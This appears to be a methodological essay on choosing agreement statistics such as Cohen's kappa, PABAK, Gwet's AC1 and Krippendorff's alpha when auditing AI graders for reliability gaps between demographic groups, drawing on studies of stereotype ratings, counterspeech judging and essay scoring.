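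*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* reanalyses a study in which two examiners agreed about 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". When the paper rearranged the agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88%.

Feinstein and Cicchetti, and Byrt and colleagues three years later, considered results like these a defect in kappa. If two examiners agree on 88% of eyes, it seems wrong for the assessment of their agreement to depend on which eyes they happened to examine. PABAK removes the prevalence term, and Räz's advice to report both indices with kappa goes back to Byrt and colleagues.

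*Bias and prevalence effects on kappa viewed in terms of sensitivity and specificity* (Hoehler, 2000) and *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter* (Vach, 2005) defend kappa on the grounds that it is harder to agree on a rare category, and that a low kappa reflects this. In the table with a kappa of 0.32, one rater said "no" 10 times and the other 15 times, and they agreed on 5 of those cases. In the balanced table, the raters said "no" 51 and 54 times and agreed on 45, so they are the better pair for anyone who cares about the "no" cases. The eye examiners agreed on "no" for one eye and disagreed about seven, so a kappa of 0.18 seems a fair description of how well they recognised a "no".

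They also object that PABAK is only raw agreement on a different scale. A program that labeled every text about group B harmless without reading it would agree with the human on 950 of the 1,000 texts and have a PABAK of 0.90. The real grader, which finds 40 of the 50 harmful texts, has a PABAK of 0.88. Kappa is zero for the program and 0.55 for the grader.

This weakness matters because researchers use PABAK to decide whether a grader is good enough. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal behaviour, counts a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement between its AI grader and people. For a yes-or-no label, that means agreeing on at least 85% of the texts. A grader that never gave the positive label would meet that threshold if people gave it to 15% of the texts or fewer.

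*RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of demographic bias in financial guidance for Indian users, reports PABAK but not kappa. Its human validators judged nearly all of the translated prompts acceptable, which can push kappa towards zero even when agreement is high. The paper is right that kappa would be uninformative there, but PABAK doesn't supply the missing information, because if hardly any translations were bad, the data can't show whether the validators would have agreed about a bad one.

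Kappa is also imprecise when one label is rare. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that small changes in the data then change kappa a lot, which gives it large standard errors. If the grader had missed ten more harmful texts in each group, kappa would fall from 0.79 to 0.77 for group A, but from 0.55 to 0.43 for group B. PABAK would fall by 0.02 in both.

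In group comparisons, critics of kappa are right that it can differ between groups even when the grader's error rates are identical, but its defenders are also right that PABAK can hide a complete failure on the rare label, which in an audit is usually the harmful one. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, add a practical reason to take a low kappa seriously. They link kappa to how much labelling errors weaken the associations a study measures, so under certain conditions kappa also indicates validity.

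Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy was to stop looking for a single number and report agreement separately for each label:

positive agreement = 2 × both flag / (human flags + grader flags)

negative agreement = 2 × neither flags / (human non-flags + grader non-flags)

Positive agreement is 0.88 for group A and 0.58 for group B. Negative agreement is 0.92 for group A and 0.97 for group B. So compared with group A, the grader and the human agree less about which texts on group B are harmful and more about which are harmless. Neither kappa nor PABAK shows this. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, positive and negative agreement don't require treating the human as correct.

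### Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha

Two other statistics often come up as alternatives to kappa. Gwet's AC1 favours group B in the example, at 0.81 for A and 0.93 for B. Krippendorff's alpha favours group A, at 0.79 and 0.55. Both use the average of the two raters' flagging rates, π, and both calculate the same quantity from it:

γ = 2π(1 − π)

If two raters flagged texts at random at the rate π, γ is how often they would disagree. With many texts and two raters, the formulas are:

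alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / γ

AC1 = 1 − observed disagreement / (1 − γ)

In group B, γ is 0.128, so alpha divides the 5.8% disagreement by 0.128 and AC1 divides it by 1 − γ, which is 0.872. As a label gets rarer, γ shrinks, so a given amount of disagreement lowers alpha more and AC1 less. For the grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.88 as the base rate falls from 40% to 5%, while kappa falls from 0.79 to 0.43. AC1 therefore favours groups with rare labels, while kappa favours groups with balanced ones.

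*Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that Cohen's kappa corrects for chance as if raters always guessed, which is unrealistic. If two experts call most cases positive because most cases are positive, kappa doesn't account for the expertise behind their agreement. For AC1, Gwet instead assumed that raters are certain about some cases and choose a label at random for the others. Nobody can observe how often they guess, so he estimated it from π, taking an even balance of labels as a sign of guessing.

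AC1 also performs well in small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022) in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality-disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, AC1 stayed close to the percentage of agreement when kappa did not. For one pair of raters diagnosing avoidant personality disorder, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.858.

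Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, regard that closeness as a weakness. They point out that γ, which Gwet called chance agreement, is an expected rate of disagreement, and they find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with it. In their example, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative one. The raters agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, which gives a kappa of −0.11 and an AC1 of 0.76. AC1 is 0.95 for the program that never flags a text about group B.

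The choice between kappa and AC1 can change how strong agreement appears on real labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators decided whether answers were complete and said "yes" in only 11.8% of cases. On the same labels, a version of kappa for several raters was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846. Landis and Koch's scale for kappa would call 0.411 "moderate" agreement and 0.846 "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke object to using that scale for AC1, since AC1 is usually higher than kappa for the same data. They leave open whether AC1 could have a role with its own scale.

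Alpha can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, so it is convenient for comparing a panel of AI graders. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses it this way, but also reports the percentage of matching labels because rare labels can deflate both alpha and kappa. With two raters and a thousand texts, alpha and kappa are nearly equal, so replacing one with the other doesn't remove the effect of the base rate.

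### Which question each statistic answers

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that agreement and kappa measure different things. A doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would give a patient the same diagnosis needs the rate of agreement, which is an absolute measure. Kappa is a relative measure of how well the raters distinguish between the patients in a particular sample. The same distinction helps when choosing a statistic for an AI grader.

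| Question about one group's texts | Statistic | In the example, better for |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the grader give the same label as a person? | Observed agreement or PABAK | B |
| How many of the harmful texts does it catch? | Sensitivity | A |
| How many of the harmless texts does it leave alone? | Specificity | B |
| When it flags a text, how often does a person agree? | Share of flags confirmed | A |
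| How much better than chance does it separate harmful from harmless texts within the group? | Kappa or alpha | A |
| How often do the raters agree, if they guess only on some texts and by flipping a coin? | AC1 | B |
| How much of the spread in scores comes from the texts? | ICC | not applicable |

Specificity and the share of flags confirmed matter most when the grader is used to delete posts, because they show how often each group would lose harmless posts. Sensitivity matters more when the grader is used to stop a chatbot from sending unsafe answers. Kappa or the ICC suits a study that uses the labels to compare texts within one group, such as replies from two chatbots to the same users. PABAK suits the rarer case in which every mismatch is equally bad, whichever label the person gave. Räz's fairness argument rests on the same assumption.

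In the example, three of the six statistics in the opening table favour group A and three favour group B. An auditor who chose among them after seeing the results could report whichever gap they liked using correct figures. Auditors can guard against this by writing down the question and its statistic before anyone labels the texts, then publishing the four counts for each group so that readers can calculate all of the yes-or-no statistics.

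## Does the risk-instrument result carry over to AI graders?

Räz simulated a statistical model that predicts reoffending from a few entries in a person's record. An AI grader reads a whole text and makes different kinds of mistakes, so we can't infer the size or direction of its gaps between groups from his results. But the mechanism behind the gaps he found also applies to AI graders. The same amount of noise can change more labels in one group than in another, and kappa and PABAK can then differ on which group has lower agreement.

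### Where the comparison breaks down

| | Räz's simulation | An AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| Source of noise | Wrong entries in the record | Random sampling, prompt wording, rubric order, other texts in the same prompt |
| Model | Fixed; the same record always gets the same score | May label the same text differently each time, and changes when the provider updates it |
| Noise in each group | Equal by design | Unknown |
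| Error-free version | The original record | None |
| Cut-off | A fixed risk score | A score the auditor chooses, or a standard implied by the rubric |

Nobody fills in a record for an AI grader, so most of its noise comes from the grading itself. A language model usually picks each word of its answer at random from a list of likely words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Random word choice at that temperature caused between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the model.

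Graders vary widely in how often they change their labels. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13–0.24% of its verdicts between identical runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. A test that only reran Haiku would find almost no noise for any group, and therefore no gap between groups. Labels also vary with the grader's prompt. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering the rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15–41% of prompts.

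The model also changes over time. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score in Sunkavalli's study by 133 points out of 1,000. Auditors who graded one group's texts with the old version and the other's with the new one could mistake this drop for a difference between groups.

### How equal noise changes labels unequally

Suppose a grader scores each text from 0 to 1 and flags it if the score is above 0.5. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and a text's noise-free score lies at a distance m from the cut-off, then:

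probability that noise changes the label = Φ(−m/s)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 0.1, the label changes 31% of the time for a text at a distance of 0.05 and 2% of the time for a text at 0.2. A group with more borderline texts will therefore have more changed labels, even if the noise is the same for every text.

This can reproduce the conflict between kappa and PABAK. In the invented example below, s is 0.1 for both groups, and the groups differ only in where their texts lie.

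| Noise-free score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20% of texts | 2% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.45 | 20% | 7% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 88% |

Comparing the noise-free labels with those from one noisy run gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate without noise | 40% | 5% |
| Labels changed by noise | 14% | 5% |
| PABAK | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.59 |

PABAK is lower for group A, which has more borderline texts, and kappa is lower for group B, where the positive label is rare. A real grader has no noise-free run, so an auditor would have to compare two noisy runs. The two runs would disagree on 20% of group A's texts and 8% of group B's, and PABAK would still be lower for group A and kappa for group B.

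Real graders often give a label without a score, so the score in this model may be only an assumption. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested a similar threshold model on graders that judge several items in one prompt, where the other items can affect the verdict. The model predicted the share of items that would receive mixed verdicts across six batches. The actual share ranged from 24.5% to 49.9%, and the predictions were off by an average of 0.4 percentage points.

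In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) report the closest text-based counterpart to Räz's result. They trained a toxicity classifier 40 times, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as the published model. These versions were not unanimous on 35% of the texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of the misogynist or misandrist texts. The same 35 versions labelled both sets, so the source of the noise was the same for each group, as in Räz's simulation. The versions also disagreed more on texts that had divided human annotators, which fits the threshold explanation. But the paper reports only raw disagreement, so we can't tell whether kappa would rank the groups the same way. The classifiers are also much smaller than the language models now used as graders.

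A gap that appears with one source of noise may not appear with another. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) also used the COMPAS data, but its variation came from training 101 models on different resamples of the defendants. The predictions were about equally unstable for both groups. The distance between the groups' distributions of self-consistency was 0.007, compared with 0.127 for another standard dataset. These models were random forests and Räz's were logistic regressions, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

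The threshold model also fails one test. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that a more lenient rubric changed the labels of ambiguous items more often than those of clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points across four graders, as the model predicts. But neutral rewording changed the labels of ambiguous items no more often than those of clear ones. If rewording simply added the same noise to every score, the ambiguous items' labels should have changed more often.

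One possible reason is that the "ambiguous" items weren't the ones closest to the graders' own cut-offs. The lenient rubric also changed between 30% and 68% of the labels on clear items, so many of those can't have been far from the cut-off either. Using the grader's own scores to estimate how far an item is from the cut-off would be safer than using how difficult the text seems to people.

### Distance, noise and severity

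A reliability gap between two groups of texts can have at least three causes. The groups may differ in base rate or distance from the cut-off, the grader may be noisier on one group, or it may grade one group more severely than the other. We can't separate distance from noise using labels alone, because the formula depends only on their ratio, m/s. A text at a distance of 0.05 with noise of 0.1 changes label as often as a text at 0.10 with noise of 0.2.

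*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) ran a grader three times on AI-generated stories for five African communities. In each run, the grader marked passages and gave each one a category. Agreement on the category between runs was 0.76 for Xichangana, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 for the other four languages. The paper takes this as a sign of greater uncertainty about Xichangana. That may be right, but agreement could also be lower because the Xichangana stories contained more borderline passages.

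Repeated numerical scores would help distinguish these explanations. The average of a text's scores over many runs estimates its position, and their standard deviation estimates the noise. Measuring severity requires different data, because a grader can apply the wrong standard to a group on every run.

| Possible cause | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Different base rates or distances | Each text's average score over many runs, compared by group |
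| Different noise | The spread of each text's scores across runs, compared by group |
| Different severity | The grader's average score minus the human average, compared by group; or an identity-swap test |

Suppose people score a text about group B at 0.55, just above the cut-off, but the grader scores texts about this group 0.10 lower than people do, so it gives this one 0.45. With s = 0.1, noise lifts the score above the cut-off in 31% of runs, and in those runs the grader flags the text, as a person would. Taking the majority label over many runs removes the noise, and then the grader never flags the text.

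Greater severity can even make a grader look more reliable in a rerun test. The same shift moves a harmless text from 0.45 to 0.35, which cuts the chance that noise changes its label from 31% to 7%. If most of a group's texts are harmless, the grader will be more consistent on them because it applies a different standard to that group.

Sunkavalli could separate severity from noise because every model scored every essay several times. Differences in severity between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs for 7.8%. A further 14.3% came from differences in how models scored particular essays. Two models could correlate about equally well with human scores and still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on average. All of these are differences between models. Finding a difference between groups of writers requires a term for each combination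 of grader and group, as in the Rasch model that Sachdeva and Boudol used for the targets of hate speech.

An identity-swap test, such as Wang and Song's, can compare severity without human ratings if both versions of a text deserve the same score.

### The simulation rebuilt for a grader

Räz's method requires only a model and two versions of its input, not correct labels. An auditor could use much the same method on an AI grader.

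1. **Set a baseline.** Choose texts for each group, fix the model version, rubric, temperature and cut-off, and grade every text once.
2. **Rerun the same prompt.** *Rating Roulette* found no significant difference in self-agreement on one benchmark when it went from three runs to as many as five, so three may be enough for a group average. Estimating the noise for each text takes more.
3. **Reorder the rubric.** *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the scores from lowest to highest, from highest to lowest and in random order. It also tries replacing the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.
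4. **Paraphrase the instructions neutrally.** The new wording should keep the same standard. If nearly all the changed labels go in one direction, the paraphrase has probably changed the severity. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* made its rubric more lenient on purpose, at least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe.
5. **Compare the groups.** For each type of change separately, calculate observed agreement, PABAK, kappa and its two indices, and the ICC if there are scores.

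Pooling the types of change would hide large differences between them. Norman and colleagues tested Qwen 3 8B, a small model, on pairs of chatbot answers. Its agreement with itself across identical runs was 0.992, but it changed 19% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. The analysis also has to be done separately for each group. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measures how much each feature of the prompt shifts the average hate score across the whole test set. A rewording that raised scores for one group and lowered them for another could leave that average unchanged.

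This procedure measures self-consistency, not agreement with people. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a grader's consistency across prompts first and comparing it with people only if it passes. That order makes sense, but passing the consistency check is weak evidence that a grader agrees with people. Qwen 3 8B had a kappa of only 0.289 on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, the passages the grader marked in Hausa matched between runs with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match, but their F1 score against the human annotations was 0.08 under strict matching.

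A gap in self-consistency may still matter in itself. Räz's fairness argument would apply if a platform removed a post on one run and kept it on the next, regardless of which label was correct.

### Raw and corrected agreement in real graders

The choice of statistic already affects published results on AI graders. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found an average gap of 39 points between raw agreement and kappa. The gap ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 points across the 21 graders, which made about 541,000 judgments over the whole study.

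Chance agreement can explain only a small part of the gap between the raw agreement of 0.85 and the kappa of about 0.48, although the paper attributes the gap to it. If the three possible verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally common, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the ties that the raw figure leaves out.

On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest raw agreement (96.4%, with a kappa of 0.841), while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa (0.875, with raw agreement of 95.6%). The difference in raw agreement is about three of the benchmark's 350 items, so these results are weak evidence about which model is better. The study doesn't compare demographic groups.

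*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares six AI graders with each other on a chatbot's answers. When they judged the safety of English answers about regulated advice and automated decisions, their labels matched 73.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was −0.04. The low alpha reflects real disagreement, since raw agreement was only moderate and Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe when the other graders mostly called them safe. On answers about violence and other overt harms, the labels matched 92% of the time and alpha was 0.60.

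Command-A, another of the six graders, shows the effect of a rare label more clearly. Its safety labels for the advice answers matched across six languages 98.7% of the time, but their alpha was 0.09.

The same study has a conflict like the one in Räz's simulation. The graders also judged whether the advice answers were culturally sensitive, in English and in machine translation.

| Language | Labels that matched | Krippendorff's alpha |
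|---|---|---|
| English | 85.4% | 0.19 |
| Telugu | 94.1% | 0.10 |

The graders were more reliable in Telugu by raw agreement but in English by alpha. The study has no human labels and doesn't compare demographic groups, so it can't show whether the two measures would also conflict on agreement with human raters. The paper's French and Farsi figures for the advice answers are identical on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.

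KR-20, a relative of the ICC that measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank the texts, also depends on how much the texts differ. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-line checklists. Haiku was wrong on 4.7% of the lines, but KR-20 was 0.522 for its labels and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have looked no more reliable.

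In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how widely the answers varied in quality. Zhu recommends also calculating the coefficient on the correct labels. In a comparison of groups, this would show how much of the gap comes from the texts. Zhu also criticises *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't grade, since the reliability also depends on the texts.

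In at least one comparison with human ratings, two measures of agreement rank demographic groups in opposite orders. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) had OLMo 2 32B, an open model, rate how relevant replies to hateful posts were. Kappa was slightly higher when the post targeted Black people (0.030) than when it targeted women (0.023), but the correlation with human ratings was higher for women (0.207 against 0.126). Both kappas are close to zero and each group has only about 200 replies, so the order of the kappas could easily change in another sample.

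## How much does agreement with people differ by group in practice?

Few studies report an AI grader's agreement with people separately for each group of texts. In those few, the gaps between groups range from almost nothing to a third of a point of kappa. Some come from samples of about 50 texts or fewer, and one of the largest gaps mostly disappears when another model does the grading.

### Stereotypes in chatbot replies

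The most detailed check comes from an October 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The study looked at chatbot replies to users whose names suggest different genders or races. GPT-4o rated each pair of replies from −1 to 1, where 1 meant a harmful stereotype, −1 a reversed stereotype and 0 neither.

To check these ratings, the researchers picked about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison, spread across the range of GPT-4o's ratings, and paid crowd workers to judge them. Forty people judged each pair, 20 from each of the two groups being compared. The workers did not see which group each reply was for.

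| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation with the average human rating | Same sign as the average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 52 | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and white | about 50 | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and white | about 50 | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and white | 43 | 0.34 | 41.8% |

GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with people's on the Asian–white pairs than on the Black–white pairs, but they matched people's in sign more often on the Black–white pairs. Neither difference is large enough to mean much. The six-percentage-point difference in sign agreement amounts to three pairs out of 50, and Eloundou and colleagues consider sign the less meaningful measure because many ratings were close to zero. If the grader gives a pair 0.02 and people give it −0.02, they agree almost perfectly but the signs don't match.

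For the correlations, a standard test converts each one with Fisher's z and divides the difference by its standard error:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of the difference = √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

The correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 become 0.97 and 0.81. With 50 pairs each, the standard error is 0.21, so the difference is about 0.8 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of 2. The difference between the Black–white and Hispanic–white correlations is about 2.1 standard errors. That would just pass as the only comparison in a study, but there are three ways to pair up the racial comparisons, and correcting for this raises the threshold to about 2.4. The gap between gender and the Hispanic–white comparison is much clearer, at 4.4 standard errors. (These figures are approximate, since the test assumes a random sample and this one was deliberately spread out.)

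The study shows that GPT-4o recognised gender stereotypes roughly as people do, but matched people less closely on some racial stereotypes. It can't show whether GPT-4o is less reliable on replies to women than on replies to men, because every pair contains a reply for each of two groups.

One of the largest disagreements between GPT-4o and human raters was over two responses to a request to explain RLHF, a method of training AI. A user called Jun got a correct answer, while a user called Brady got an invented one about intestinal gas. GPT-4o gave this pair the maximum stereotype rating of 1.00, but the human average was −0.07. GPT-4o's rating may have been high because the pair fits a stereotype about Asian people and technology, while people may have seen only a silly mistake.

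Eloundou and colleagues think the low Hispanic–white correlation may be partly due to GPT-4o finding fewer stereotypes of this kind, which left only 43 pairs in the sample. They could not tell whether the chatbot produced fewer such stereotypes or GPT-4o was worse at recognising them.

They also had other models rate the same pairs, and the results suggest the grader was at least part of the problem. The table shows each model's correlation with the human ratings.

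| Grader | Women and men | Asian and white | Black and white | Hispanic and white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.39 | −0.09 |

Llama 3.1 405B's ratings reached a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings on the Hispanic–white pairs, so inconsistent or overly uniform human ratings can't explain GPT-4o's 0.34. The gap between the gender and Hispanic–white comparisons was 0.13 for Llama 405B and 0.52 for GPT-4o. The comparison between graders isn't quite even, since GPT-4o's own ratings determined which pairs were sampled. Still, someone who validated only GPT-4o could easily have concluded that stereotypes about Hispanic people are hard for AI graders in general.

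The sign statistic gives strange results for some of these models. Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the sign of the human average on only 10% of the Black–white pairs, while random guessing would match about half. This is probably because the Claude ratings were averages of ten sampled answers and many of them were exactly zero, which has no sign to match.

### Replies to hate speech

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, the November 2026 study in which kappa and correlation ranked women and Black people in opposite orders for relevance, has a fuller breakdown by group. Its 12 open models rated 1,400 human-written replies to hateful posts on four qualities, and five experts provided the human reference. The breakdown covers one model, OLMo 2 32B. These are its results for coherence, meaning whether the reply makes specific arguments against the post:

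| Target of the hateful post | Replies | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 463 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 226 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Black people | 176 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 151 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Immigrants | 135 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Jews | 117 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Other groups | 129 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Kappa was lowest for replies to posts about women, but the correlation was lowest for replies to posts about immigrants. The groups ranked differently again on relevance and suitability (whether someone could post the reply unedited). Agreement on relevance was highest for replies to posts about LGBTQ+ people, whether the model scored single replies or compared two, while agreement on suitability was lowest for replies to posts about women. No group had consistently higher or lower agreement across all four qualities, and the paper warns against reading the differences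 as bias against particular groups.

The sample sizes support that warning. The largest difference between two groups' correlations, 0.49 for Black people and 0.25 for women, is about 2.8 standard errors by Fisher's z. This falls short of the threshold of about 3.0 after correcting for the 21 comparisons among seven groups. The figures for pairs of replies to the same post are even less reliable, because some groups had fewer than 30 pairs.

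The bigger problem is that the grader hardly agreed with the experts about any group. Across all 12 models and three styles of prompt, the highest weighted kappa for scores of single replies was 0.19. The experts gave 95% of the replies a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, which lowers kappa in the same way as a rare label. Four of the models also gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 combinations of prompt and quality. A grader that gives every reply the same score has a kappa of zero for every group, so it would pass any test that only checked whether kappa was equal across groups.

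### Empathy towards patients

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis. Both models then rated the speeches for empathy from 1 to 3. Four members of the research team also rated ten of GPT-4o's speeches for each of four patient groups: African women, African men, European women and European men.

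The human raters found significantly less affective empathy (sharing the patient's feelings) in the speeches to African women than in those to European women (p = 0.029). The difference was not significant in Claude's ratings (p = 0.075) or GPT-4o's (p = 0.138). Yao and colleagues conclude that the AI graders failed to detect a difference that people noticed.

This conclusion is too strong. Both graders also gave the speeches to African women lower scores on average, with t-statistics of −1.90 for Claude and −1.57 for GPT-4o, compared with −2.38 for people. Only the human difference was significant, but that is weak evidence of a disagreement when the three results are this close and each group has ten speeches. To show that a grader misses the difference, the study would have to test whether the human gap is larger than the grader's.

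The results for men are less reliable. All four people rated the speeches to women, giving 40 ratings per group, but only one person rated the speeches to African men and a different person rated those to European men. The raters' average scores for affective empathy ranged from 2.10 to 2.75, so any difference between the two groups of men could come from the raters.

In all four groups, GPT-4o gave its speeches significantly higher average scores for affective empathy than people did, while Claude's averages did not differ significantly from the human ones in any group. The study doesn't report whether the graders and people agreed, within each group, on which speeches were more empathetic.

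### Answers to riddles from 57 communities

The largest comparison, *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses much newer graders. It collected 6,191 original riddles from native speakers in 62 communities, each defined by a country and a language. Language models answered the riddles, and two AI graders, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged whether the answers were correct. The study compared the graders' labels with native speakers' labels on 25,370 answers from 57 communities, about 445 per community. It groups answers by the community whose culture the riddle is about.

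Overall, each grader agreed with the native speakers at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.84. By community, kappa ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. With around 445 answers and a fairly even balance of labels, a kappa of 0.65 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole range.

It's less clear that the graders were worse at judging Swahili answers. Swahili is one of the eight hardest communities, where the models got between 4% and 14% of riddles right on average. Correct answers that rare would lower kappa even if the graders were no worse. Nguyen and colleagues balanced their sample by score as well as by community, which should have reduced this effect. The counts of correct and incorrect labels for each community would show by how much.

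People also disagreed with each other more in some communities than in others. In 19 communities, a second native speaker relabelled some of the answers, and the kappa between the two people ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. This is a wider range than that of the kappa between graders and people. The other 38 communities have no second set of human labels, so a low kappa between graders and people there could come from the riddles, the people or the graders.

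The graders also made a type of error that could affect communities unequally. Each grader rejected 25–29% of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the reference answer, but only about 5% of those the speakers had simply marked correct. A community with many local names for the same thing would have more valid alternatives, so the graders would wrongly reject more of its answers.

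### Essay scores by the writer's group

Essay scoring has a longer history of such comparisons than chatbot grading does. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared the two kinds of score by gender, ethnicity and country. Computer scoring then relied on measurable features of the writing. On an older version of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, the program and the human raters gave notably different average scores to some demographic groups. These differences did not affect students' results because the testing company used the program only to check the human scores.

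The best-known study of a language model is *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, by Johnson and Zhang (2024) of ETS. They tested a model that had seen no example essays. FutureEd's *From the Field* gives figures from a draft of their work, in which GPT-4o scored 13,121 student essays on a scale of 1 to 6.

| Writers | Human average | GPT-4o average | Difference |
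|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Asian American | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| White, Black and Hispanic | not given | not given | about 0.9 for each |

GPT-4o graded everyone more harshly than human raters did, and the gap was about 0.2 points larger for Asian American students. Johnson and Zhang considered this difference unfair, though not very large. The Hechinger Report cautions that one study doesn't prove a consistent bias against Asian Americans, and that other versions of AI sometimes give different results.

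Human raters gave Asian American writers high scores on average, and GPT-4o seems to have been harshest on good essays, so it may not have responded to anything specific to this group. It gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that people had given a 5. Other machine graders have shown similar patterns. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites one study in which machine marks clustered towards the middle of the scale, and another in which they were too generous to weak psychology essays and too harsh on strong ones.

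A rough calculation shows that this could account for the whole gap. Suppose GPT-4o's score rises by two-thirds of a point for each extra point from the human raters, whoever wrote the essay. The human average for Asian American students was 0.6 points above the overall human average, so GPT-4o's average for them would be 0.4 points above its own overall average of 2.8. That is 3.2, the figure in the table.

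But a group with a low human average should then have a smaller difference than the overall 0.9, and the reported difference was about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that human raters gave Black students slightly lower scores than Asian and Pacific Islander students on a similar set of American essays. Averages rounded to one decimal place are too coarse to settle the question. It would help to compare GPT-4o's scores for Asian American and white students whose essays got the same human score.

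Asian American students lose more points under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If GPT-4o compresses everyone's scores, stretching its scale would fix the problem without any information about the writers. If it gives Asian American students lower scores than others with equally good essays, a gap would remain after stretching the scale.

Later studies have looked more at the writer's first language. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) asked a model to score essays and to guess each writer's gender and whether they were a native English speaker. When the model guessed the language background correctly, its scores were further from the human scores for non-native writers than for native writers. When it guessed wrongly, its scores were closer for non-native writers. Differences by gender were mostly insignificant.

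The model may score writers differently once it identifies them as non-native, or the essays it identifies correctly may be harder to score regardless of what it infers about the writer. The model presumably identifies non-native writers by their English, so these essays are probably the ones with the most unusual grammar and phrasing. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to tell the model the writer's background and vary it for the same essay.

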